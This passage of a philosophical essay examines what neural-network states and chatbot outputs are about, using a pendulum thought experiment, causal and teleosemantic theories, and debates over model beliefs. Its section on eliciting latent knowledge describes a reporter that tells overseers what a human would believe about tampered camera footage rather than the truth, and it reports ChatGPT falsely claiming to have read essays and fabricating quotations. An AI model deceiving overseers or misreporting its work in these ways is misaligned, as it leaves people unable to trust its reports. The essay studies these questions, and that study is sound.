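The disjunction problem concerns the different things that can start the chain, such as the flies and bees that set off the frog's detector, or the weight and the moth that set off the angle unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists other unwanted causes, and they have counterparts in networks. An electrode can activate a brain cell, and an engineer can set a unit's activation by hand. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of a dog when no dog is there, and a question about pendulums can activate the log model's states in an empty laboratory.

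Correlation during training can't pick out the pendulum. Suppose the observer misjudges the angle in 5% of entries and misprints 2% of them. A state that copied each entry would match the text every time, the observer's belief 98% of the time and the true angle only about 93% of the time. More generally, if the angle affects the text only through the observer's belief, and the model receives only the text, then

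I(state; angle) ≤ I(state; belief) ≤ I(state; text),

where I measures how much information two quantities carry about each other. Each link can lose information about the pendulum but can't add any. If a state were about whatever it correlated with best, it would never be about the pendulum rather than the text, and by the same reasoning it would be about the network layer just before it. With a clean camera and a good lens, the angle and the position of the patch determine each other, so the correlations tie. An identifiability theorem doesn't break the tie, because a code that recovers one also recovers the other. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the same difficulty for attempts to infer what models represent from how similar their activations are.

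### Several routes to one state

Fred Dretske gave two answers. In the first, from 1981, he proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period. For example, a teacher makes sure that a pupil's state responds to dogs and not to foxes. If a fox sets it off after that period, that is an error. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning, and that a fox shown just before the end would also have set off the state, so the pupil may have learned "dog or fox".

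A network's training does end at a definite point, when engineers stop changing its weights. Dretske could also reply that if moths had often landed on the lens during training, the camera model would have made bad predictions and training would have corrected it. But this kind of correction could not determine whether the model's state refers to the pendulum or to its image, because training scores every prediction against an image.

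Dretske's 1986 answer, which Garson defends, is that a state is about the cause shared by the different routes that lead to it. Suppose an animal can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and both lead to the same internal state. The state is about the snake, because both routes begin there. It isn't about the visual impression or the sound, since either can produce the state without the other. Dretske accepted that this doesn't work for a creature with only one route, such as a bacterium that detects north with an internal magnet.

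A model with one fixed camera and constant lighting is like the bacterium, because each angle produces only one image. An engineer could change this by moving the camera during training, or by adding a microphone that picks up the squeak of the pivot. If every picture and sound of the weight at twenty degrees left then produced the same activation, the angle would be the obvious thing those inputs had in common.

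A sceptic could still say that the activation is about a long list of pictures and sounds. Dretske answered that an animal that can learn new signs has no fixed list. For example, a rat that recognises snakes by sight and sound may learn to recognise them by smell. Gradient descent can add signs to a network's list, but only until the engineers freeze the weights. After that, a defender of Dretske's answer would have to rely on how the network acquired its list.

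In the log model, "eleven degrees left" and "11° L" may produce the same activation, which suggests that the activation isn't about either wording. But the two wordings have both the pendulum's angle and the observer's belief about it as causes, so Dretske's argument excludes the wordings but not the belief. If several people kept the log independently, or if a sensor wrote some of the entries, the nearest cause shared by all the entries would be the pendulum itself, and the argument would then support the pendulum as what the activation is about.

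### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory compares the connections between a state and its causes. A state means *dog* if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that dogs cause the state.
- Anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, while dogs would still cause it if the other thing didn't.
- This dependence holds at a given time, and doesn't merely reflect which connection came first.

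Foxes set off the state because people mistake them for dogs. Foxes would not set it off if dogs did not, but dogs could still set it off if foxes never did. The theory is supposed to treat the moth the same way. The moth sets off the angle unit only because it looks like the weight, so the unit is about the weight.

The theory has more trouble with the image, as Fodor discussed. Suppose we paint the weight the same colour as the wall. The weight no longer affects the unit, but a dark patch still would. If we instead changed the network to ignore dark patches, the weight would lose its effect too. The weight's connection to the unit depends on the patch's, but not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the unit's state is about the patch. The moth would also still activate the unit after we repainted the weight, which casts doubt on the intended verdict about moths. By similar reasoning, a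 log model that recognised only one wording for each angle would have states about the wording.

Adding more routes helped Dretske's theory, but it leaves Fodor's unable to assign the unit any content. If many different pictures and sounds can activate the unit, breaking its connection to any one of them leaves it connected to the pendulum through the others. No single connection is then one on which all the others depend, as Fodor's theory requires.

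The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that electrodes could cause a brain state whether or not dogs did. This problem is routine for neural networks, because researchers who run interventions set activations directly, and their edits work whether or not a pendulum causes the same activations. Fodor's second condition therefore seems to fail for any unit that someone has edited.

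### Looking further back

Karen Neander's theory combines causes with functions that come from selection. Mendelovici and Bourget's review, *Karen Neander’s A Mark of the Mental*, gives the basic rule: a sensory state represents C if the system that produces it has the function of responding to C by producing that state. Toads, for example, have brain cells that respond to worms. But the system that activates those cells also has the function of responding to worm-shaped images on the retina, because responding to those images is how toads caught worms.

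Neander therefore adds that if one candidate carries information about a second, but not the reverse, the state is about the second. In her sense of information, effects carry information about their causes. The dark patch carries information about the pendulum, so the camera model's unit is about the pendulum. By the same rule, the log model's state is about the pendulum rather than the words or the observer's belief, provided that training gave the state the function of responding to the pendulum.

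Most people would want this answer, but the rule may pick out a cause further back than the pendulum. If a draught moved the weight, the weight's position carries information about the draught. If training also gave the unit the function of responding to draughts, the rule would make the unit about them. Peter Schulte makes a similar objection with imaginary insects that turn red when they eat potassium, which toads need. Neander wants the toad's state to be about visible features such as redness, but her rule makes it about potassium.

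Schulte instead chooses the most unified cause, meaning the one least like an arbitrary list, and breaks ties by choosing the most immediate. For a camera model trained from many positions, that cause is the pendulum. For the log model, it seems to be the observer's belief, which is as unified as the angle and closer to the words. Garson considers the preference for unified causes ad hoc. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that newer theories based on information also place content at the wrong link in the causal chain.

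### A frozen camera, a popular error and a misprint

To find out which link a state follows, an experimenter has to create cases where the links don't match. In the first case below, the video freezes while the pendulum keeps swinging. In the second, everyone in the building believes the pendulum stops by midnight and writes accordingly, but it is still moving slightly then. In the third, the observer sees the angle correctly but types the wrong word.

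| Case | Pendulum | People's belief | Model's input | What the state's value would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera | 10° right | (not in the chain) | Image of 20° left | 20° left: the image; 10° right: the pendulum |
| Popular false belief | 1° left | At rest | "At rest" | 0°: the belief and the text; 1° left: the pendulum |
| Misprinted log | 11° left | 11° left | "Eleven degrees right" | 11° right: the text; 11° left: the pendulum and the belief |

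A log model whose state had the value 0° in the second case and 11° left in the third would be tracking people's beliefs. But even a clear result would not settle what the state is about. If the camera model's unit stays at 20° left when the video freezes, its state could be correct about the image or mistaken about the pendulum. A guard watching the same frozen video would also think the weight was at 20° left, and that would be a false belief about the pendulum.

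If the unit instead moves on to 10° right, that would be good evidence that the network continues the motion internally when the image stops making sense. But the unit could still be about what a working camera would have shown. Similarly, a state that corrects the misprint matches the pendulum, but it also matches what a log without misprints would have contained.

An experiment with contradictory training text suggests that models treat misprints and popular errors differently. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training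 text would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution a probability of 59%. When the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule, that probability was 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the length of the answers. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions in either condition. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception, and some probability shifted from its solutions to the correct ones.

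A log model might discount misprints because they resemble the random errors, and reproduce a popular false belief because it resembles a consistent false rule. It could do both by following whatever was regular in the text, even though its state would appear to follow beliefs.

Researchers have also searched activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found such directions reliable mainly for recalled facts, and unreliable when a model had to compute and store intermediate results. For recalled facts, the true statement is often the one people write most, so success on them is only weak evidence that a direction tracks truth rather than popular belief.

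### A class of appropriate texts

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that language models represent a class of appropriate texts, rather than the structure of natural languages or the world itself. The argument comes from the philosophy of scientific models. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when someone misuses it to navigate Brussels, so what a map represents must depend on norms for its use, not on what a particular user does with it. A language model's makers set many of these norms when they choose its training texts and fine-tune it to be helpful.

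On this view, if the input is "Venus is a" and the output is "planet", the output stands for the English word, not a kind of astronomical object. A conversation with a chatbot is a fiction in which the user imagines a text and supplies its connection to the world. The view also fits a log model that corrects the misprint, since an appropriate log would have contained "left".

Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that the outputs represent texts. One is that tokens are often fragments of words, a point that Baggio and Murphy also raised. But letters are fragments of words too, and sentences written with them can still be about the world.

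Another argument is that language models train on text, whereas a model trained on molecular data represents molecules. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that language models learn patterns in human language about the world, not patterns in the world. This contrast is hard to maintain for the pendulum log. If a sensor records "11.0", that presumably counts as data about the pendulum, and it isn't obvious why the same number should be only text when an observer types it.

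Developers call their products language models but also offer them as assistants that answer factual questions. Ruyant thinks offering them this way encourages misuse. But if norms of use determine what a model represents, a widely accepted practice of asking it about the world could change what it represents.

Ruyant's account concerns what a whole model represents for the people who use it, so it doesn't rule out that the model's internal states have content of their own. A barometer's makers could decide that its dial represents the chance of rain, but the mechanism inside would still respond to air pressure.

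### A brain in a vat and a model in a simulator

In 1981 Putnam imagined that every conscious being had always been a brain in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences. The arrangement had come about by chance, so there was no programmer who had seen a tree or a vat. Putnam argued that when these brains used the word "vat", it wouldn't refer to vats, because nothing would connect their use of it to real vats. If we were such brains, our sentence "We are brains in a vat" would therefore be false.

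The distality problem also arises for Putnam's brains in a vat, because he left open what their word "tree" would refer to if not to real trees. It might refer to trees in the brains' shared illusion, the electrical impulses that cause the illusion, or the features of the program that produce those impulses.

Suppose engineers train a copy of the camera model entirely on video from a simulator. The unit could be about the dark patch in the rendered frames or about the number θ that the simulator uses to draw them. If the engineers vary the lighting and the position of the virtual camera, θ is the better candidate by Dretske's reasoning. Unlike Putnam's computer, the simulator has programmers, who wrote its equation to describe real pendulums, so on their interpretation θ stands for a real pendulum's angle. But that alone doesn't make the unit stand for a real pendulum's angle, because the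 network learned only from the frames.

Next, the engineers connect the model to a camera in front of a real pendulum. The weights are the same, but a real pendulum now causes the activations. On a theory that uses only current causes, the unit's reference could change immediately. On a theory based on selection, the reference depends on how we describe the unit's function, as it does when an engineer points a copied model at a second pendulum. If the function was to track the simulator's θ, every response to the real pendulum is an error, but if it was to track whatever pendulum produces such images, real or simulated, the responses can be correct.

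Fodor's theory can't easily settle whether the network's state is about the real angle or the simulated one. The theory requires one connection to depend on the other but not the reverse. If the two angles produce identical images, anything that stops the network responding to one will also stop it responding to the other, so the dependence runs both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same problem for jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once called jade because they couldn't tell them apart.

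Further training on the real pendulum could gradually change what the unit is about, as the real pendulum came to explain more of why the network has its current weights. Some philosophers similarly think that if a traveller were secretly moved to Twin Earth, their word "water" would eventually refer to XYZ. There may be no exact moment when the change happens. If the engineers freeze the weights before connecting the real camera, training can't produce this change.

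### Reporting the facts or what a human would believe

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, met a version of this problem when they asked how to get accurate reports from a system that predicts what cameras will show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts the video each possible plan would produce, and people judge which forecasts look good. But under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. A predictor that forecasts the fake video correctly presumably has information about the tampering.

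Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's internal states. People can train it only on cases they understand well enough to label. At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training:

- A **direct translator** converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. If the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the translator checks whether a diamond is at any position inside the vault.
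- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every case that people label correctly, so they have the same training loss on those cases. When the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

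One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could satisfy this by using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would depend on the predictor's state without reporting the information in it.

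This problem is partly easier than the philosophers' one, because the two reporters carry out different computations. An engineer who staged a theft, and so knew the truth, could tell them apart in that case. But identifying the direct translator this way would leave open whether the predictor's states were about the diamond or about future video.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts from human concepts of things people care about but can't observe directly, such as whether strangers are happy. People want those strangers to be happy, not just to look happy. An AI system might learn someone's preferences from how they rank pictures of possible worlds. If the person notices mass killings only when the pictures include news coverage, the system may learn to prefer worlds where killings stay out of the news.

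To do better, the system would need to know what the person's concepts refer to in the world. Wentworth asks which variables in the environment, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's world model, and what such a correspondence would consist of. The question seems answerable for trees, because examining one tree provides information about others, and even an alien with very different concepts could discover that pattern. But someone may also care about the happiness of ghosts, which corresponds to nothing in the world.

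Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment on *The Pointers Problem* that nobody should impose from outside one method of matching concepts to the world. People already have experience discovering that something they valued doesn't exist, and Demski thinks an AI system should learn how they would, on reflection, want to handle such cases.

Demski later adopted a version of teleosemantics, on which a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a city and not the other way round. Each carries the same amount of information about the other, but the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the city.

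The theory doesn't easily distinguish between the two reporters in the vault, because training optimises both to match the same human labels. However, Demski suggests that solving this problem may depend on the information in the predictor's states and not on their meaning. If the guards could read from those states that the diamond was about to disappear, they could reject the plan without deciding whether the states were about the diamond or the video.

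## Whether the system itself means or believes anything

A unit in the camera model could represent the pendulum's angle without the model believing anything about the pendulum. Some brain cells represent edges without believing that there are edges. Only a whole system could have beliefs, desires or intentions, so a theory of what its parts refer to doesn't settle whether it does.

### Original and derived intentionality

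Searle distinguishes two kinds of intentionality, or aboutness. The ink in the pendulum log is about the pendulum only because people write and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The observer's belief about the pendulum doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it, so its intentionality is original. Searle holds that computers, like the ink, have only derived intentionality.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that this distinction separates people from machines. He imagined someone who wants to hibernate until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot must find energy and avoid dangers that its builder can't foresee, so it has to make its own plans. On Searle's view, its states are still about things only because of what the builder wanted. But natural selection similarly shaped human beings to preserve and pass on their genes. Dennett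 argued that if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too, and nothing has the original kind.

A defender of Searle can answer that the robot gets its aims from a person with thoughts, while genes don't want anything and natural selection has no thoughts to pass on. This difference seems real, but it doesn't clearly put a trained network in the same category as the ink. Engineers chose to train the log model to predict words, but nobody decided which activation would stand for the pendulum's angle.

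Some philosophers instead hold that intentionality depends on consciousness. Searle came to think that a state can be intentional only if it could in principle become conscious. Others hold that all intentionality comes ultimately from experience. If they are right, we can't know whether a network's states are about anything until we know whether the network is conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein set such theories aside because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have the required experiences.

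These views have to explain how people can have beliefs without any experience. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of someone who believes, while asleep, that Paris is the capital of France. Searle can allow this, because the sleeper could wake up and think about Paris. He has more difficulty accounting for the cells that represent edges, because their activity never becomes conscious.

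### The argument that a chatbot's sentences mean nothing

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a chatbot's sentences lack even the derived meaning of a photocopied book. They reason that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

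For the first premise, they describe a speaker, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can all see that it is a baseball bat, so they take her to mean that. Most people would still judge Sita's statement false, although it would be true on her listeners' interpretation. Her intention therefore seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about.

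Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. The same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and even within English, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada. Something has to connect a speaker to one set of conventions, and they think only the speaker's attitudes can do that. These attitudes needn't be deliberate thoughts. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and she intends to talk about the animal in the sense that a thought containing the first concept explains what she says.

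One of their own examples makes the first premise look less secure. Suppose Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They accept that the original speaker's intention determines what Sita has reported, even if she doesn't know what the speaker intended. They think people rarely use ambiguous words this way, but a language model might do so routinely.

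They would reply that Sita at least intends to defer to the other speaker. Mandelkern and Linzen think any intention needed is "lightweight", perhaps no more than a general intention to take part in a linguistic community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that such an intention can't determine which of two ordinary English meanings "bat" has on a given occasion. This is a good objection if only intentions can determine that, but Mandelkern and Linzen can answer, as they do about "kiwi", that the surrounding words usually do.

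They support the second premise partly by claiming that a model gives "bat" the same vector whether the word means the animal or the equipment. This is true only at the start of the computation. As Grindrod explains, a transformer repeatedly replaces each word's vector with one that depends on the surrounding words, which is how it can distinguish a river bank from a financial one.

They also argue that a transformer can't tell whether its vectors encode language, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. But signals in the optic nerve aren't labeled as coming from an eye, and we don't conclude from this that people can't represent what they see.

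On Goldstein and Levinstein's account of implicit intentions, whether a model has them is largely an empirical question. They cite research that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's computations as it wrote poetry. The model activated features for possible rhyming words before it wrote the line leading to them, which looks something like a lightweight intention to write a particular word. An intention to tell someone about an animal would also require a state that represents the animal, so the second premise depends on the unresolved dispute over what a model's activations refer to.

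### Meaning without a speaker's intentions

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) reject the first premise. They think the conventions and mechanisms behind human language give a chatbot's sentences their ordinary meaning, whether or not the chatbot has a mind.

They discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised essays it had not retrieved, told her it had read "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. We can call these statements false and the quotations fabricated only if we give the words their ordinary meanings.

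Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the words have only "ersatz" meaning, which means we pretend they have those meanings. A reader pretends that a competent speaker wrote the text and chooses an interpretation that is likely to be informative. On this account, ChatGPT's statement about reading every word is false only within the pretence. That is consistent, but the pretence has to follow English conventions so closely that it is hard to see what real meaning would add in such a clear case. Their view is more plausible when the conversation doesn't favour one meaning of an ambiguous word over another.

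Grindrod makes the related claim that linguistic intentionality can occur without mental intentionality. Speakers' intentions may have been needed to establish a convention, but it doesn't follow that every later speaker needs such intentions to use it. He supports his claim with two theories of language.

Evans's later account of names divides a name's users into producers and consumers. Producers can recognise the thing and add to what people associate with its name, while consumers rely on information that producers supplied. For example, everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". A language model would be a consumer of every name it uses. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, so Grindrod has to remove that condition to apply the account to language models.

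The other is Millikan's theory, on which linguistic forms survive because they benefit both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for example, survive partly because they give hearers true beliefs. A new sentence can inherit this function whatever its producer has in mind. Unlike an ant that traces a sentence in sand, a language model arguably reproduces the declarative form because of this function, since the function helps explain the patterns of use the model learned.

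Hattiangadi and Schoubye, arguing against Lederman and Mahowald, object to this sort of inheritance. Suppose people spoke a language with the same sentences as English, used in the same patterns, but with very different meanings. A model trained on their writing would have the same weights and outputs, so the meanings would have made no difference to it. But a photocopier is also unaffected by what the words mean, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. The model differs from the photocopier in that it writes new sentences, since both are insensitive to meaning.

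### Working out what a system believes and wants

Even if a chatbot's sentences can have meaning without a mind behind them, the chatbot might still have beliefs. Donald Davidson and David Lewis approached the general problem by asking how someone could interpret a person from scratch, a project called radical interpretation. Chalmers explains that Davidson's interpreter has only the person's behaviour as evidence, while Lewis's knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl and has to work out his beliefs, desires and the meanings of his words.

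The interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of Karl. His actions should tend to satisfy his desires if his beliefs are true, and his beliefs should be reasonable given his evidence. Interpretationism, which Davidson and Dennett held in different forms, is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour.

More than one attribution can explain the same behaviour. Suppose an agent has to say which side of the vertical the pendulum is on. Let p be the probability it gives to "left", and let L and R be the values it places on answering correctly when the weight is on the left and on the right. If it gets nothing for a wrong answer, it says "left" when

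pL > (1 − p)R.

One interpreter says that the agent thinks the weight is equally likely to be on either side but cares three times as much about being correct when it is on the left. Another says that the agent cares equally about being correct in both cases but thinks there is a 75% probability that the weight is on the left. Under both interpretations, the left side of the inequality is three times the right.

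Giving the agent new evidence doesn't distinguish the two interpretations. If the agent reads a log entry that is six times as likely when the weight is on the right, the ratio falls from 3 to 0.5 under both, so both predict that the agent will switch to "right". As with gravity and the length of the pendulum's rod, the data determine only a combination of the two quantities. To separate them, the interpreter could offer an extra reward for correct answers, but would have to assume that the agent valued the reward equally whichever side the weight was on.

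If a person wrote what a chatbot writes, we would assume they wanted to be cooperative. Frankish (2024) asks in *What are large language models doing?* whether we can assume the same of language models, and which beliefs and desires would motivate them. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two explanations under which it would still have a psychology. Each session might produce a different agent with its own beliefs and goals, or a single agent might always want to please the user and therefore say things it doesn't believe.

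### Reading attitudes from the network

Engineers are closer to Lewis's position than to Davidson's because they can inspect a network's weights and activations. If they found a state that encoded the agent's probability for "left", they might be able to decide between the two interpreters. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that such states exist. When researchers trained transformers on sequences produced by processes with hidden states, the transformers' activations encoded how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far.

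Chalmers calls the more general project propositional interpretability. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. He proposes a "thought logging" system that would list an AI system's most important propositional attitudes as they change. During a chess game, the log might record that the system has the goal of winning, assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen, and therefore has the goal of moving its queen.

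Such a log would have to identify more than concepts. An active concept of war doesn't show whether a system believes that a war has begun, fears one or wants to start one. Chalmers reviewed several methods and found that none could yet produce a broad, reliable log:

- **Editing facts.** Researchers changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. But when they gave it "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".
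- **Probes.** These can read statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" by finding which name goes with which country. Researchers need to know the true answers to train them, and it isn't clear how to find the corresponding truth about a system's goals.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** These networks break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One study of Claude 3 Sonnet used 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of the features that researchers can interpret seem to correspond to concepts rather than complete propositions.
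- **Written reasoning.** A model's step-by-step reasoning is already in sentences, but it can omit or misstate what actually produced the answer.

Researchers have since trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another network's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein report that these "activation oracles" work well beyond the cases they were trained on. They are closer to the open-ended log that Chalmers wants, although someone still has to check whether their answers are correct.

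Chalmers allows the log to contain "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind, so that he needn't first settle whether AI systems have one. A thermostat has such attitudes, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. An engineer could therefore compile a useful log for a system that believes nothing in the ordinary sense. But if the contents of attitudes depend on a system's surroundings, the log would also need information from outside the network. Chalmers suggests that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" will often do in place of "water". That would help predict what the system does, but it leaves out the reference to H₂O that externalists want to explain.

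### Goldstein and Levinstein's verdict

Goldstein and Levinstein consider representations separately from dispositions to act. Their five conditions for representation are that internal states carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They argue that language models satisfy all five.

The evidence on reasoning is less direct than the evidence that states carry information. In one experiment, GPT-4 read stories about home-made objects and judged whether each one counted as, for example, a mop. Like people's judgements, its judgements depended more on an object's physical structure and use than on why someone had made it. This might mean GPT-4 uses a causal model of tools similar to people's, but the researchers tested only its answers and did not draw that conclusion.

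Goldstein and Levinstein also reply to three sceptical challenges. One is that models lack contact with the world. They reply that a capable model could form hypotheses about the causes of its text, much as scientists do about things they can't observe, and that the objection doesn't apply in the same way to models that receive images. Another is that models are "stochastic parrots", trained only to predict words. They reply, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, that representing the world may help with the predictions.

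The third challenge is that models only memorise. Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an Othello network that predicted moves as well in games with one of the four possible openings as in other games, even though researchers had left all games with that opening out of its training. They also cite a small network that first memorised sums in modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of a clock face) and later learned a method that worked for new ones. These experiments show that networks can go beyond memorisation, but the networks were small and each learned a single task. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge contrary evidence from larger models, some of which learn "A is B" but fail to infer "B is A".

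They find the evidence on action harder to judge. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. An earlier version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously been the one receiving them, which suggests that it took the other player's position into account. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, since they break a task into steps, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants the program to work and believes that a certain file contains the error.

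Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. Users set the agents' goals, the agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and their training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first two seem weaker than the third. An employee can adopt an employer's goals and really have them, and a person who can't form new memories still has beliefs during a conversation. Some chatbots and agents also save information between sessions. But if no single set of beliefs and desires explains an agent's behaviour across small changes in its prompt, interpretationism gives us little reason to attribute one to it.

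They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but that it remains an open question whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions.

### What would have the beliefs

It is also unclear what "the system" is. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, can continue one log by an observer who thinks the pendulum is at rest and another by an observer who thinks it is swinging. It would be odd to attribute either belief to the model because of what it wrote.

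Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory, not to a model or a piece of hardware. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Suppose one user tells a chatbot that someone removed Hugo, the observer's pendulum, on Monday, and another user says that Hugo is still there. The same weights produce conflicting answers in the two conversations. The beliefs contradict each other if we attribute them to the weights, but they are consistent within each conversation.

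Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting companion a user seems to meet in a conversation is an illusion. A data centre in Vancouver might compute one reply and a data centre in Virginia the next, with only the written record connecting them. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They think a chatbot's character arises in the exchange between user and model, as each anticipates the other, so it can continue even if the computation moves to another data centre.

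Their test for whether the character has a mind comes from Dennett. A pattern is real if it gives a shorter description of something than a complete list of its physical details, and a system has beliefs if attributing them allows efficient and accurate predictions. Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*, fails this test because nobody needs to attribute beliefs to the ball to predict what it will do. Characters in Dungeons & Dragons also fail. Attributing beliefs to a queen and a bard helps predict the game, but the minds of the two players explain it better.

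The same reasoning might count against a chatbot's character if the language model were like a player with a mind of its own. Keeling and Street reject this interpretation. To settle this, we would need to know whether one set of beliefs and desires for the model predicts its conversations better than a separate set for each character. Goldstein and Levinstein's two explanations of unstable answers differ on this point.

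The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence, which gives some support to looking for a model's beliefs beyond its weights. A conversation doesn't change the weights, but it does change the model's activations and answers, so Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might have beliefs that last only while it processes a conversation.

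An agent with memory can keep such information for longer. Suppose it learns that Hugo has gone, saves this in a file and reads the file the next day. The file alone has no more beliefs than the observer's log, and the weights alone contain nothing about Hugo's removal. If anything believes that Hugo has gone, the best candidate is the working agent, which combines the file and the weights and can act on the information. If an engineer later replaced the language model but kept the file, the agent would still have the information about Hugo but might use it to pursue different goals.
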